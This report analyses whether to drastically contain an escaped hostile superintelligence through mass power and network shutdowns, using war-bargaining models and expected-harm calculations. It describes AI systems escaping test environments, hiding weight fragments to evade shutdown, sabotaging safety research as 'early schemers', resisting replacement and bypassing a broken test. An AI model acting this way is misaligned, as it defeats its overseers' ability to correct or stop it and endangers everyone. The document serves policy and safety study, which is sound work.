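# The costs of drastically containing a hostile superintelligence that cannot be negotiated with

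## The dilemma and the terms needed to discuss it

Drastic containment is a proposed last resort against an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has escaped human control. Governments or companies would switch off the networks, computing or electricity that the system runs on, even though millions or billions of uninvolved people rely on the same equipment. Nobody has had to do this, and the system most likely to require it, a hostile superintelligence, is still hypothetical. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, observes that AI safety research has focused almost entirely on preventing an escape and hardly at all on responding to one.

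Suppose an AI system has copied itself onto computers in dozens of countries, including rented servers, company machines and probably people's home laptops. It has taken over control systems at utilities and factories, and it is carrying out a plan that would kill most people or leave them permanently powerless. Its developer cannot shut it down, because the copies run on machines the developer does not own and nobody has fully listed. Attempts to bargain have failed. Officials believe they could now stop it only by taking down the internet and much of the electricity supply across several continents, perhaps for weeks. Hospitals would lose power once their generators ran out of fuel. Water pumps would stop, and food distributors would lose the systems that tell them what to send where. Many people with no connection to the AI would die, but if the officials do not act, everyone may be killed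 or left permanently powerless.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, makes much the same starting assumptions. He assumes that the system has spread around the world or soon will, and that someone has already established that it is a likely, imminent and catastrophic danger.

Experts disagree widely about whether anything like this could happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, records that some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. In February 2026 the review judged that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control. Parts of that judgement soon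 became outdated. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, describes how OpenAI's models got out of a closed testing environment in July and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. In response to such alarm, the computer scientist Vishal Misra said that the agents had done what their training taught them to do, and that the testing environments had very lax security. This is a fair objection, because the July agents were working towards goals that people had set. The episode is therefore decent evidence that AI systems can get out, but much weaker evidence that one would turn on humanity. An October review, *Assessing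 the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates the plausibility of loss-of-control scenarios as weak but still recommends continued monitoring. The developers seem to want plans anyway. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, Anthropic, OpenAI and others have been running scenarios of a runaway AI.

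### The terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. It is *hostile* if it pursues goals that lead it to harm people on a large scale, with or without malice. For example, a system determined to acquire computing power could harm people because they use electricity that it needs and might try to switch it off.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *loss of control* as a situation in which nobody any longer controls one or more AI systems, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". A chatbot that threatens its user does not qualify, because its owner can still turn it off. Vermeer's definition is broader, since it covers any AI operating outside human control in ways its developers or users did not intend, however easy it is to regain control. But he considers only the most extreme incidents,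 so in practice the two definitions cover similar cases. A *rogue AI* is the system responsible for the loss of control.

Gruetzemacher stresses the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". If people cannot regain control at all, a response plan is useless, and only preparations made beforehand could have helped. If they can regain it through a terrible sacrifice, officials can plan a response and must decide whether to use it. The dilemma exists only then, because officials would choose a measure that required little sacrifice if one would work, and no sacrifice would help if control were impossible to regain. Unfortunately, the officials in the case above would probably not know which situation they were in.

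In this report, *containment* means stopping a rogue AI from spreading and acting after it has escaped, without necessarily destroying it. Earlier writers used the word for confining an AI at its source, in a sealed "box". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try*, contrasts confinement at the source with stopping a superintelligence at the point where it tries to do harm. *Neutralisation* means removing the threat, so that people can safely lift the containment.

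Stopping a hostile system may not eliminate it, because it could be waiting to restart. Gruetzemacher imagines one that splits up its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hides the pieces on household devices, along with a small program that follows the news. When the program finds signs that governments are restoring the networks, it reassembles the system, which resumes with the experience of one failed attempt. A blackout might therefore stop the system within hours but have to continue for months while people hunted for copies, with growing harm to bystanders. Gruetzemacher thinks that leaving part of the shutdown in place indefinitely, or replacing the networks and computers altogether, would almost certainly work. He doubts that anyone would choose either unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's existence.

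### A shared dependence on infrastructure

An AI system, however clever, runs on hardware that sits in a building and needs power, so cutting the power looks like an attractive way to stop it. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a Scientific American article from September 2026, Vermeer calls a local cut-off technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and a global one almost impossible.

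Gruetzemacher names five things that an advanced AI system would need in order to function worldwide:

- data centres
- networks
- autonomous robots
- production facilities
- power generation and distribution

The five are listed roughly in order of how much collateral damage shutting each one down would cause, from data centres (the least) to power (the most). A system would need all five to operate globally, though some of them could keep it running on their own in one region.

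Some of these targets are easy to find. Colossus, a data centre where xAI trains its Grok models, would use as much electricity in a year at full capacity as 200,000 American homes, according to an article archived in the AI Incident Database. But Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that running a finished model takes far less computing than training one, so the sites that could host an escaped system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. Officials may therefore not know which sites to shut down. Gruetzemacher accepts that they may then have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately, and most of the worry about bystanders comes from this possibility.

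People depend on the same equipment. Vermeer lists industrial control systems, finance, traffic control and public safety among the services that now run over the internet. A faulty software update from a cybersecurity firm demonstrated this dependence on a small scale in 2024. Ortutay recounts that it grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, small businesses and government offices around the world, even though the power was on and the internet still worked.

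The overlap is also growing because people increasingly depend on AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, argue that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of American critical infrastructure, and that operators are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks. So even a measure that switched off AI and left everything else running would hurt people wherever a utility or hospital had come to rely on AI.

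### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher sorts responses by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Against a system that is actively resisting, the classes look like this:

| Class | Scale | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolating particular machines, deploying another AI as a countermeasure |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on networks and computing | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying the system computing power, disabling robots |
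| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Cutting off power and production, at catastrophic cost to bystanders |

Class 0 covers more than its name suggests. It includes the full range of hardware shutdowns described in *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting an entire data centre. The paper warns that broader shutdowns may do more collateral damage. Class 0 also includes cutting one data centre off from the electricity grid, provided nobody else loses power, although Colgan and colleagues rank grid disconnection as the last and most costly of six steps for stopping an escaped system.

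The jump to Class 1 is probably abrupt. An incident too big for one data centre is likely to involve many copies or many cooperating agents, and Gruetzemacher thinks shutting down two or three sites is unlikely to be enough. Class 1 also rests on the assumption that the system depends on infrastructure officials can reach. They would need to check this, because a sophisticated system may have moved onto consumer devices.

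Gruetzemacher expects Class 2 measures to harm billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. He would use them only when humanity is about to lose power over its own future, and only after verification with extremely high confidence, which he concedes may take time. Nuclear weapons could cause the same conditions through a *high-altitude electromagnetic pulse* (HEMP), the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere, which can damage electronics and power grids. *Drastic containment* means any measure that disables infrastructure on which many uninvolved people depend, which includes Class 2 and the broader measures in Class 1. To decide whether to move up a class, Gruetzemacher compares the damage from the incident with the damage from the response.

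### Adversarial and accidental loss of control

Gruetzemacher calls a loss of control accidental when it involves no opponent. In his examples, AI agents might interact too fast for people to supervise, or compete for energy or money until they drained a vital system. A society might also rely on AI for so many years that it lost the skill or the collective will to switch it off. Loss of control is adversarial when an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction between active and passive loss of control and focuses on the active kind, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both.

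The distinction affects which response is sensible. An accidental spiral tends to stop once someone breaks the links between the systems involved, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which trip automatically and reset quickly, like a halt in stock trading or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Because an adversary adapts, he recommends deliberate escalation against one, with people holding each step until they have verified that the threat is gone. He considers automatic triggers mostly unsuitable for Class 2 because of the harm that would follow from a *false alarm*, meaning a decision to contain a system that was not a catastrophic threat.

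The dilemma concerns a superintelligence that is deliberately hostile. An accidental cascade of failures could also do enormous damage, but it would have no plan to defeat and no aims to bargain over.

Adversarial systems also vary, and Gruetzemacher sorts them by how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves in infrastructure. One that is neither very capable nor well embedded is a nuisance. A swarm of simple agents copying themselves across cloud servers and home devices is hard to eradicate, even if no single agent is very capable. A highly capable system that has only just escaped still depends on particular computers and networks, and is briefly vulnerable. The case at the beginning, a system both highly capable and deeply embedded, is the worst combination, and officials may face it if they don't act while the system is still vulnerable.

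### Who would bear the costs

*Bystanders* are the people harmed by containment who neither built the system nor chose the response. The largest group is probably ordinary users of networks and AI services. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that even an AI shutdown could disrupt daily operations worldwide, and advises organisations to plan for one. Patients are a smaller group but face far greater danger, since a power cut could kill a person on a ventilator.

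Vermeer notes that if the United States used HEMP against a rogue AI, it would cripple the infrastructure of countries that had not agreed to its use and that might take the explosions for a nuclear attack. Gruetzemacher thinks no single country could manage a widely spread system without either cooperating with other nations or violating their sovereignty.

Future people have a stake on both sides. Extinction would prevent them from ever living, and permanent subjugation would leave them under a system they could not remove. A badly handled recovery could also restrict them, which is why Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by whether it avoids concentrating power and keeps humanity's options open. Other AI systems may have a stake too, since shutting down data centres would stop many that had taken no part in the attack. Whether that would harm them depends on whether an AI system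 can have interests of its own, which is unsettled.

### Four positions and three questions of fact

Four broad positions compete over what to do in such a case:

- Bargain first, because even a poor settlement might cost fewer lives than a shutdown.
- Accept the harm, however large, if it is the only way to avert a worse one.
- Refuse to sacrifice bystanders, because people who had no part in creating the danger are not there to be spent on removing it.
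- Use force earlier, against the projects that might build a hostile superintelligence, so that nobody ever faces the choice.

The choice among them depends largely on three disputed questions, though someone who refuses on principle may care less about the answers. The first is whether drastic measures would stop the system. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide. The second is how many people the measures would hurt, which depends on what fails, for how long, and how well people have prepared. The third is whether officials with the legal power to act could recognise the emergency in time. This difficulty arose in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, where a key need was to establish who or what was behind the attack.

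## Whether a hostile superintelligence is really beyond negotiation

The officials in the opening case had already tried to bargain with the AI and failed. It matters a great deal whether they were right to stop trying, because a shutdown that kills bystanders is much harder to defend if a tolerable settlement was available. Someone who says that nobody can negotiate with a hostile superintelligence could mean any of three things:

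- It will not communicate.
- It prefers fighting to any deal that humans could accept.
- Humans cannot trust it to keep a deal.

A system can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. For example, an AI might talk politely with officials while planning to break every promise it makes.

Refusal to communicate is the weakest reason to give up on negotiation. Enemies sometimes settle on limits without discussing them, as when each side holds back its poison gas because it expects the other to do the same. Silence can also be a tactic. As DiGiovanni points out in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), an AI might cut off communication with a rival so that the rival gains nothing by committing to high demands. A silent superintelligence might therefore be holding out for better terms. The other two meanings of "cannot be negotiated with" are more serious, and both depend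 on what each side expects to get from a fight.

### What each side could gain from a deal

The usual way to study whether a hostile superintelligence is beyond negotiation comes from research on war between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight, given that fighting destroys things both sides want. Both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war leads to.

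His model carries over easily to an AI. Suppose that the AI and humanity both want something they can divide, such as energy or computing power, and count the whole of it as 1. Under a peaceful deal, the AI gets a share x and humans get the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability p, and otherwise humans do. The fighting itself does harm a to the AI and harm h to humans, measured in the same units. If humans fight by drastically containing the AI, h includes the harm to bystanders.

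On average the AI can expect p − a from a fight, so it prefers any deal in which x is larger than that. Humans can expect 1 − p − h. They prefer any deal that leaves them more, which means any deal in which x is smaller than p + h. Both sides therefore prefer peace whenever

p − a < x < p + h

The shares between these limits make up the *bargaining range*, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. The range is a + h wide, so such a deal exists as long as fighting costs anything.

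If the sides are evenly matched (p = 0.5) and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, each can expect 0.4 from a fight. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both better off than fighting.

Now suppose the AI is almost certain to win and would lose very little by fighting, with p = 0.99 and a = 0.001. It can expect 0.989 from fighting and will accept no less, so humans get at most 0.011. A deal is still possible, but the terms are dreadful for humans. They might well take it, since fighting would give them a one in a hundred chance of winning and they would also lose h.

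This gives people who want to bargain first a good argument. The more bystanders a shutdown would kill, the larger h is, and the more that humans should be willing to concede to avoid it. At even odds, raising h from 0.1 to 0.4 raises the most that humans should concede from 0.6 to 0.9. But an AI that understood this would probably ask for more.

Fearon needs three assumptions to show that a deal exists. Both sides must recognise that there is a true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Neither side may prefer an even chance of getting everything to a certain half. The thing in dispute must also be divisible. Fearon thinks states nearly always meet this last condition, because they can pay each other to make up the difference, as the United States did when it bought Alaska from Russia.

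With a superintelligence, the last assumption seems doubtful. Suppose people need 0.02 of the disputed resources to stay alive. In the lopsided case the AI will leave them no more than 0.011, which is no better for them than defeat because they can't live on it. The AI then prefers fighting to any deal that humans could accept, even though it bears them no malice and has made no mistake. The same would be true of an AI that wanted people dead as an end in itself, since no division of resources would satisfy it. People could try to trade for a larger share, but they would have little to offer a system that expected to take everything anyway.

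### Promises the AI would have no reason to keep

A deal can also fail when both sides would like it. If each side again loses 0.1 by fighting, and the AI has only recently escaped, so that p = 0.3, humans can expect 0.6 from fighting now and the AI can expect 0.2. Both would be better off with a permanent settlement that gave the AI 0.3 and humans 0.7.

But suppose the AI keeps acquiring computers, and p will eventually rise to 0.9. It could then get 0.8 by fighting, so it will demand at least 0.8, whatever it promised earlier. That will leave humans with at most 0.2. Because they can foresee this, they won't believe any promise of more, and they are better off fighting now for 0.6. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it once its power has grown. The AI is worse off too, since it would rather have 0.3 in peace than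 0.2 after a fight.

One obvious way out is for the AI to pay in advance. Fearon checks this in a longer version of the model, in which the two sides divide the resources afresh in every period, for ever. Let each period count for δ times as much as the one before, let p₁ and p₂ be the AI's chances of winning now and later, and let c be the cost of war to humans. Even if the AI hands over everything in the first period, humans do better to attack whenever

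δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

With δ = 0.9 and the other numbers as before, the left side is 0.51 and the right side is 0.001. Humans would get a total of 1.81 by keeping the peace and 6.9 by fighting, because the one good period they get from peace doesn't make up for all the bad ones that follow.

Fearon uses this reasoning to explain preventive war between states. He notes that the weaker side has a commitment problem too. If humans could bind themselves to fight later, even when fighting was no longer in their interest, the AI would gain no leverage from its growth. In practice that would probably mean an automatic shutdown, and Gruetzemacher rejects automation for the most drastic measures because of the danger of a false alarm.

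Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power are common to such cases. These shifts make agreement difficult even when the bargain itself is what makes one side stronger. Fearon's example is Finland, which refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad. The Finns feared that Stalin would use the advantage to press for more, and their refusal led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Computers are like those islands for an escaped AI. It wants them for its own purposes, but they also determine how strong it will be at the next negotiation, so conceding some could lead it to demand more next time.

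People often keep promises because they expect to deal with each other again. This works badly when one betrayal can end the relationship for good. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, neither can rely on the threat of retaliation for protection, because he couldn't retaliate once he was dead. The threat would be similarly unreliable against an AI that could exterminate people or subjugate them permanently.

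A superintelligence may be able to bind itself in ways that people cannot. DiGiovanni suggests that advanced AIs could retrain themselves to honour a commitment, or let others inspect their workings to confirm it. But his model concerns two AIs, and humans would have to tell whether a much cleverer AI's commitment was real. The same ability would also let an AI commit irrevocably to a threat. If one side has irrevocably committed itself to taking 70% of what is in dispute and the other to taking 50%, they will fight even though both told the truth about their commitments.

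### Why war between AI and humanity might be likely

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He thinks three causes of war would be unusually strong in a conflict between such systems and humanity: information failures, power shifts and missing focal points.

An information failure occurs when the sides disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chances of winning at 0.9, humans put them at 0.3, and each side would lose 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting, the AI will demand at least 0.8 and humans will offer at most 0.4. Goldstein expects disagreements like this because nobody knows how to turn an AI's test scores into odds of victory, and there has been no earlier war between AI and humans to learn from. He also expects people to be overconfident. Some may never accept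 that a machine could be a party to a negotiation.

Talking may not show each side how strong the other is, because both have reasons to bluff. Fearon recounts that before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew its forces were better than Russia believed but could not prove it without spoiling its plan of attack. Similarly, an escaped AI that wanted to show officials they would lose might have to reveal the hidden copies or stolen access it was counting on.

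Power shifts produce the commitment problem already described. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect them: AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI systems can help build better ones. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, because gradual growth leaves the sides time to adjust their bargain. He adds that an off-switch is very hard to bargain over, because an AI that agreed to have one would be agreeing to become weaker.

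*Focal points* are obvious lines that both sides can recognise and expect each other to respect, such as a river or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. They help to keep wars limited. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. Each side therefore does best by matching what it expects the other to do. Without a line that both expect to hold, they may end up in a total war, with 0.1 each.

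Many of the usual limits on fighting would be missing in a war with an AI. Humans spare enemy civilians partly so that the enemy will spare theirs, but an AI may have no civilians and no cities. Its data centres may be in human cities, and Goldstein notes that there might then be no obvious way to attack it without killing many people. Even if both sides wanted to spare bystanders, they might not be able to work out how.

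Goldstein proposes remedies for each cause. To reduce disagreement about the odds, he suggests better tests of AI capabilities, war games, research into how AI systems reach decisions, and AI systems that weigh evidence as people do. He would slow the shift in power by limiting capability growth and barring AI systems from improving AI systems. To create focal points, he suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, possibly Antarctica, or publishing a list that equates each human city with a cluster of computers. He would also encourage trade and give AI systems a place in democratic institutions.

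Most of this would have to be in place long before an emergency. Officials probably could not arrange the transfer of Antarctica while an AI was taking over power stations. The limits on growth are more promising, because some containment measures might have the same effect. If officials could restrict networks and computing enough to hold p at 0.3, the AI would have less to gain from breaking an agreement later, and a permanent settlement might become credible. Bargaining and limited containment could then support each other, provided the AI did not get round the restrictions.

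Goldstein excludes systems that are dramatically stronger than humans from his analysis, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows. Strategic models of conflict, he writes, have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills". Fearon's formula gives a similar result, since the most that humans can get from a deal approaches nothing as p approaches 1 and a approaches 0. Goldstein's reasoning is therefore a better guide to a rogue AI in its early days than to the fully developed superintelligence that people fear most.

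### Trade and payment as alternatives

The most developed case for bargaining comes from law. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that present law pushes people and AI systems towards war, and that giving AI systems some ordinary commercial rights would help. Like Goldstein's other work, their argument concerns moderately powerful AI systems.

At present an AI is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40%, the owner will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to resist, which gives people another reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein represent the result as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does best for itself by attacking although both would be better off at peace. Their illustrative payoffs, with the human payoff first, are:

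| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If the AI is peaceful, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. Humans do better by attacking in either case, and so does the AI.

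Threats of punishment do little to change this, because an AI that already expects its owner to switch it off has little more to lose. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more capable, and humans would lose whatever the AI gained from it.

They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They accept that a contract in which each side agreed not to destroy the other would be worthless, since nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. But small contracts could work. People might give an AI computing power in exchange for the cure for a cancer. Each side would give up something it valued less than what it received, and over many years the gains could become enormous, but an attack would end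 them.

This answers the problem of the gunslingers. If future trade raised the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000 for each side, neither would gain by killing a peaceful partner for 5,000. Peace would still depend on trust, because a side that expected an attack would do better to attack as well (1,000 instead of 0). Salib and Goldstein admit that these rights would not prevent every catastrophic conflict. Their argument also requires people to keep having something the AI wants to buy.

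A second proposal is that developers pay misaligned AIs to cooperate while the AIs are too weak to take over. Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris make this proposal in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025). They define an early schemer as an AI that secretly works against its developers but has less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. They imagine one in 2028 that quietly sabotages safety research because it has no realistic chance of seizing power. Its developer never finds out and, later that year, deploys a more capable successor that eventually takes over.

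The developer might have prevented this by making the first AI an offer. In the proposal, the developer gives money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI shows how it is misaligned, stops its sabotage and reports the security holes it knows about. Most of the money might stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

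An early schemer could have good reasons to accept a deal, because it expects to be replaced by a newer model whose goals may be quite different. Many possible AIs would also be satisfied with fairly little, because they would care more about their own well-being or some limited cause than about controlling everything. Stastny and colleagues guess that most AIs' goals would be unrelated to human values rather than directly opposed to them, so the main obstacle would usually be how much the AI wanted in return.

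They see the credibility of human promises as the main obstacle. An AI cannot enforce a contract in court, and humans can lie to it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that developers can plant false beliefs in a model through training, so it may reasonably suspect that a generous offer is another test. Even if it believes the offer, it may expect people to take the money back later. The *Taxonomy* therefore favours payments that the AI can check for itself and that people cannot easily reverse.

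An AI that has escaped may find some of this easier, because it can read the news and check what people tell it. The *Taxonomy* mentions a sanctuary for escaped schemers that would rather retire on an allowance than attempt a takeover. But an escaped AI also needs to know whom it is dealing with, because a single company cannot promise it a share of humanity's future, and one government cannot stop another from cutting the power. People would most want the AI to promise not to take over, but that promise is also among the hardest things to verify.

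These are good reasons to set up ways of paying AI systems early, but they are much less useful to officials facing a superintelligence that is already winning. Stastny and colleagues say that a powerful AI that always wants more would ignore such offers and try to take over, unless people could offer it something huge, such as a substantial part of the future. The *Taxonomy* also warns that AI progress could be so fast that deals are hardly ever both necessary and possible. Developers might be able to control one model without paying it, then find its successor too powerful to buy off.

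### Whether it would leave humans a small share

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against the hope that a superintelligence with no need to bargain might still leave people alone because they need so little. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so the AI would lose almost no energy by leaving a gap for it.

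Yudkowsky answers that an AI would still give something up by sparing humanity, even if the amount were tiny. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 unless he wants to, even though he can afford it. An AI with no interest in human survival would likewise have no reason to give up even a small part of its resources.

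He also doesn't think that trade would save people. Under the principle of *comparative advantage*, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In his example, one country needs 26 hours to make the hot dogs and buns it wants, and the other needs 50. When each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45. But this assumes that both countries go on existing. A superintelligence could instead take the land and sunlight that people live on and use them itself. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work did not always cover the cost of their hay.

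Salib and Goldstein argue that people may keep a comparative advantage in some work for longer than many expect. They may be right, but their argument still faces a serious problem. People also have to produce more value for the AI than it could get from the resources that keep them alive, and comparative advantage does not guarantee that.

Yudkowsky also considers an easygoing AI that takes a little and stops. He doubts that developers would be satisfied with one, because training an AI to solve harder problems tends to make it more persistent. His example is a computer-security test of OpenAI's o1 model, in which the software it was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found another way in, started the software itself and read out the answer. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fits the same pattern, although persisting at an assigned task is very different from wanting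 all the Sun's light.

One reply accepts the argument about indifference but questions whether the AI would be indifferent. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a superintelligence might care about people slightly, and that this could be enough because meeting their needs would take so little of its resources. Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, or about 0.1% of his wealth, which is a far larger fraction than the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. But he chose the causes, and an AI that cared a little about something like people might keep a few as pets or prefer some distorted version of them. Sparing Earth could also mean giving up far more than the sunlight if the AI wanted to take the planet apart for materials.

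Another reply is that the AI might one day meet other superintelligences, which would be less willing to trust it if it had destroyed its makers. This is very speculative. The others might consider humans too weak to count as partners, in which case killing humans would be little evidence of how the AI treats its equals.

Fearon's model suggests another reply, that the AI might spare people out of caution. The most it would concede to avoid a fight is 1 − p + a, its chance of losing plus its cost of fighting. If people needed only sunlight, the AI would do better to leave them theirs unless that sum were below one part in 2.2 billion, which would require it to be almost certain of winning at almost no cost. But peace is also risky for the AI, because the survivors might build a rival superintelligence and could not easily make a credible promise not to. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore seems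 about right for an overwhelmingly powerful and completely indifferent AI, but he has not shown that an escaped AI would be either while people could still fight it.

### When the premise holds

Officials would consider drastic containment only if they thought it had a reasonable chance of working. If it does, then p, the AI's chance of winning, is well below 1 and the AI has a good deal to lose, so it should prefer some settlements to a fight. If the AI is to humans as humans are to ants, negotiation is hopeless, but a blackout probably is too. So if people could stop an AI but could not bargain with it, something other than its strength must be what rules out negotiation.

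The most likely reason that negotiation would fail is the commitment problem. An escaped AI that takes over more computers every day is growing more powerful, and people may have no way to confirm that it will keep its word. It might also wrongly believe that a blackout would fail, and officials might be unable to change its mind without revealing their plans. Less likely, but worse, it might want people dead as an end in itself, or insist on resources that people cannot live without. Officials who had ruled out all of these obstacles would have poor grounds for calling the AI beyond negotiation, even if it had refused several offers.

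They would have to find out quickly. In the worked example, what humans could expect from fighting would fall from 0.6 to zero if talks dragged on until p had risen from 0.3 to 0.9. A highly capable AI is most vulnerable just after it escapes, so long talks then could waste the best opportunity to stop it with little harm. A hostile AI would also know this and, if it is gaining strength, would have every reason to keep talking, so its willingness to talk is poor evidence of good faith.

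Officials could reduce the loss by preparing containment while they talked, and by asking at once for concessions they could check. The AI might hand back particular data centres or explain which security holes it had used. Such concessions would be more useful than promises because they would weaken the AI immediately, and an AI that was only stalling would be reluctant to make them. The AI could still give up a hundred servers and keep a thousand hidden, so even after a generous concession, officials would not know how much of the system was left.

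## The case for accepting mass harm to prevent extinction

If bargaining fails, officials still have to decide whether to cut the power. One view is that they should, even if the blackout would kill a great many people, because the AI is about to exterminate or permanently subjugate humanity. On this view, the AI would kill most of the blackout's victims anyway, and the survivors would have a future. People who hold this view accept that the deaths would be a catastrophe, but they think extinction or permanent subjugation would be a greater one, and that officials who allowed it to avoid causing deaths themselves would have chosen badly.

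Gruetzemacher would accept mass harm from Class 2 measures, such as widespread power cuts, but only if officials have verified with extremely high confidence that humanity is about to lose control of its future, and the highest political authority has given its approval. He adds that if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure, protocols agreed beforehand might have them shut it down by default.

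### The expected-harm test

Supporters of this view need a way to compare a harm that is nearly certain with a larger one that may never happen. The usual method is to multiply the loss by its probability. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), Kent applied this method to the risk that a particle collider could destroy the Earth, multiplying the chance of disaster by the world's population. For an American collider, one published upper limit on the risk was about one in 50 million over ten years, which gives as many as 120 expected deaths. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), add that a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss, because people who dislike risk will think it worse.

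Containment can be treated in the same way. Let q be the probability that the threat is real, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the harm that containment does to bystanders. If the threat is real, suppose the chance of catastrophe is r without containment and r − s with it, so that s is the reduction that containment achieves. The expected loss from doing nothing is qrL. The expected loss from containing is q(r − s)L + C. Containing is therefore better when

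q × s × L > C

Suppose, purely for illustration, that L is 8.2 billion deaths, which is roughly everyone alive, and C is 400 million. The break-even value of q × s is then C / L, or about 4.9%. If officials think there is an even chance that the threat is real (q = 0.5) and that a blackout would cut the chance of extinction by 20 percentage points (s = 0.2), then q × s is 10%. The blackout would avert 820 million deaths on average and cause 400 million, so it passes the test. If it would cut the chance of extinction by only 5 points (s = 0.05), it would avert 205 million deaths on average and fail.

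The test is slightly biased against containment, because it counts all 400 million deaths against it even if the AI goes on to kill everybody. Multiplying C by the chance that humanity survives corrects for this. The measure with s = 0.05 still fails. Even if a real threat would be certain to kill everyone without a blackout, the corrected C is 210 million deaths, just over the 205 million averted.

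The correction matters much more when extinction is nearly certain. If officials knew that everyone would die without a blackout, almost any measure with a chance of working would be justified, because the bystanders would have so little to lose. The case for accepting mass harm is most persuasive in this situation, but officials could hardly ever know that they were in it.

### The threshold rule and what it leaves out

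Gruetzemacher also proposes that the threshold for using a class of measures should be "roughly proportional to the damage that class of Containment itself would cause". Under this rule, officials should consider a blackout that would kill hundreds of millions of people only in an incident of about that size or larger.

This rule sensibly excludes absurd responses, such as blacking out a continent to stop a bank fraud. But it compares only L with C, while the expected-harm test also uses q and s. The test requires L to be more than C divided by q × s, which is ten times C when s is 0.2 and forty times C when s is 0.05. In the example, L is about 20 times C, so the blackout satisfies the rule in both cases but fails the test when s is 0.05. The rule would then allow a blackout that was expected to kill more people than it saved.

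Gruetzemacher's demand for verification makes up for the missing q by stopping officials from acting on a threat that probably isn't real, but nothing in the rule makes up for the missing s. Suppose officials have proved that an AI is hostile and think it has a 50% chance of killing everyone. A blackout that reduced that chance to 48% would avert 164 million deaths on average but cause 400 million, or 208 million after excluding people the AI would have killed anyway. It would satisfy both the rule and the verification condition, yet do more harm than good. Officials therefore need a separate estimate of whether the measure would work, and the engineering evidence on that is discouraging.

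There is also some doubt about whether the rule refers to damage already done or damage threatened. If it means damage already done, officials would have to wait until hundreds of millions of people were dead, and a clever AI might do nothing visible until it was ready to win. Gruetzemacher probably means damage threatened, because he reserves Class 2 for an imminent loss of human power.

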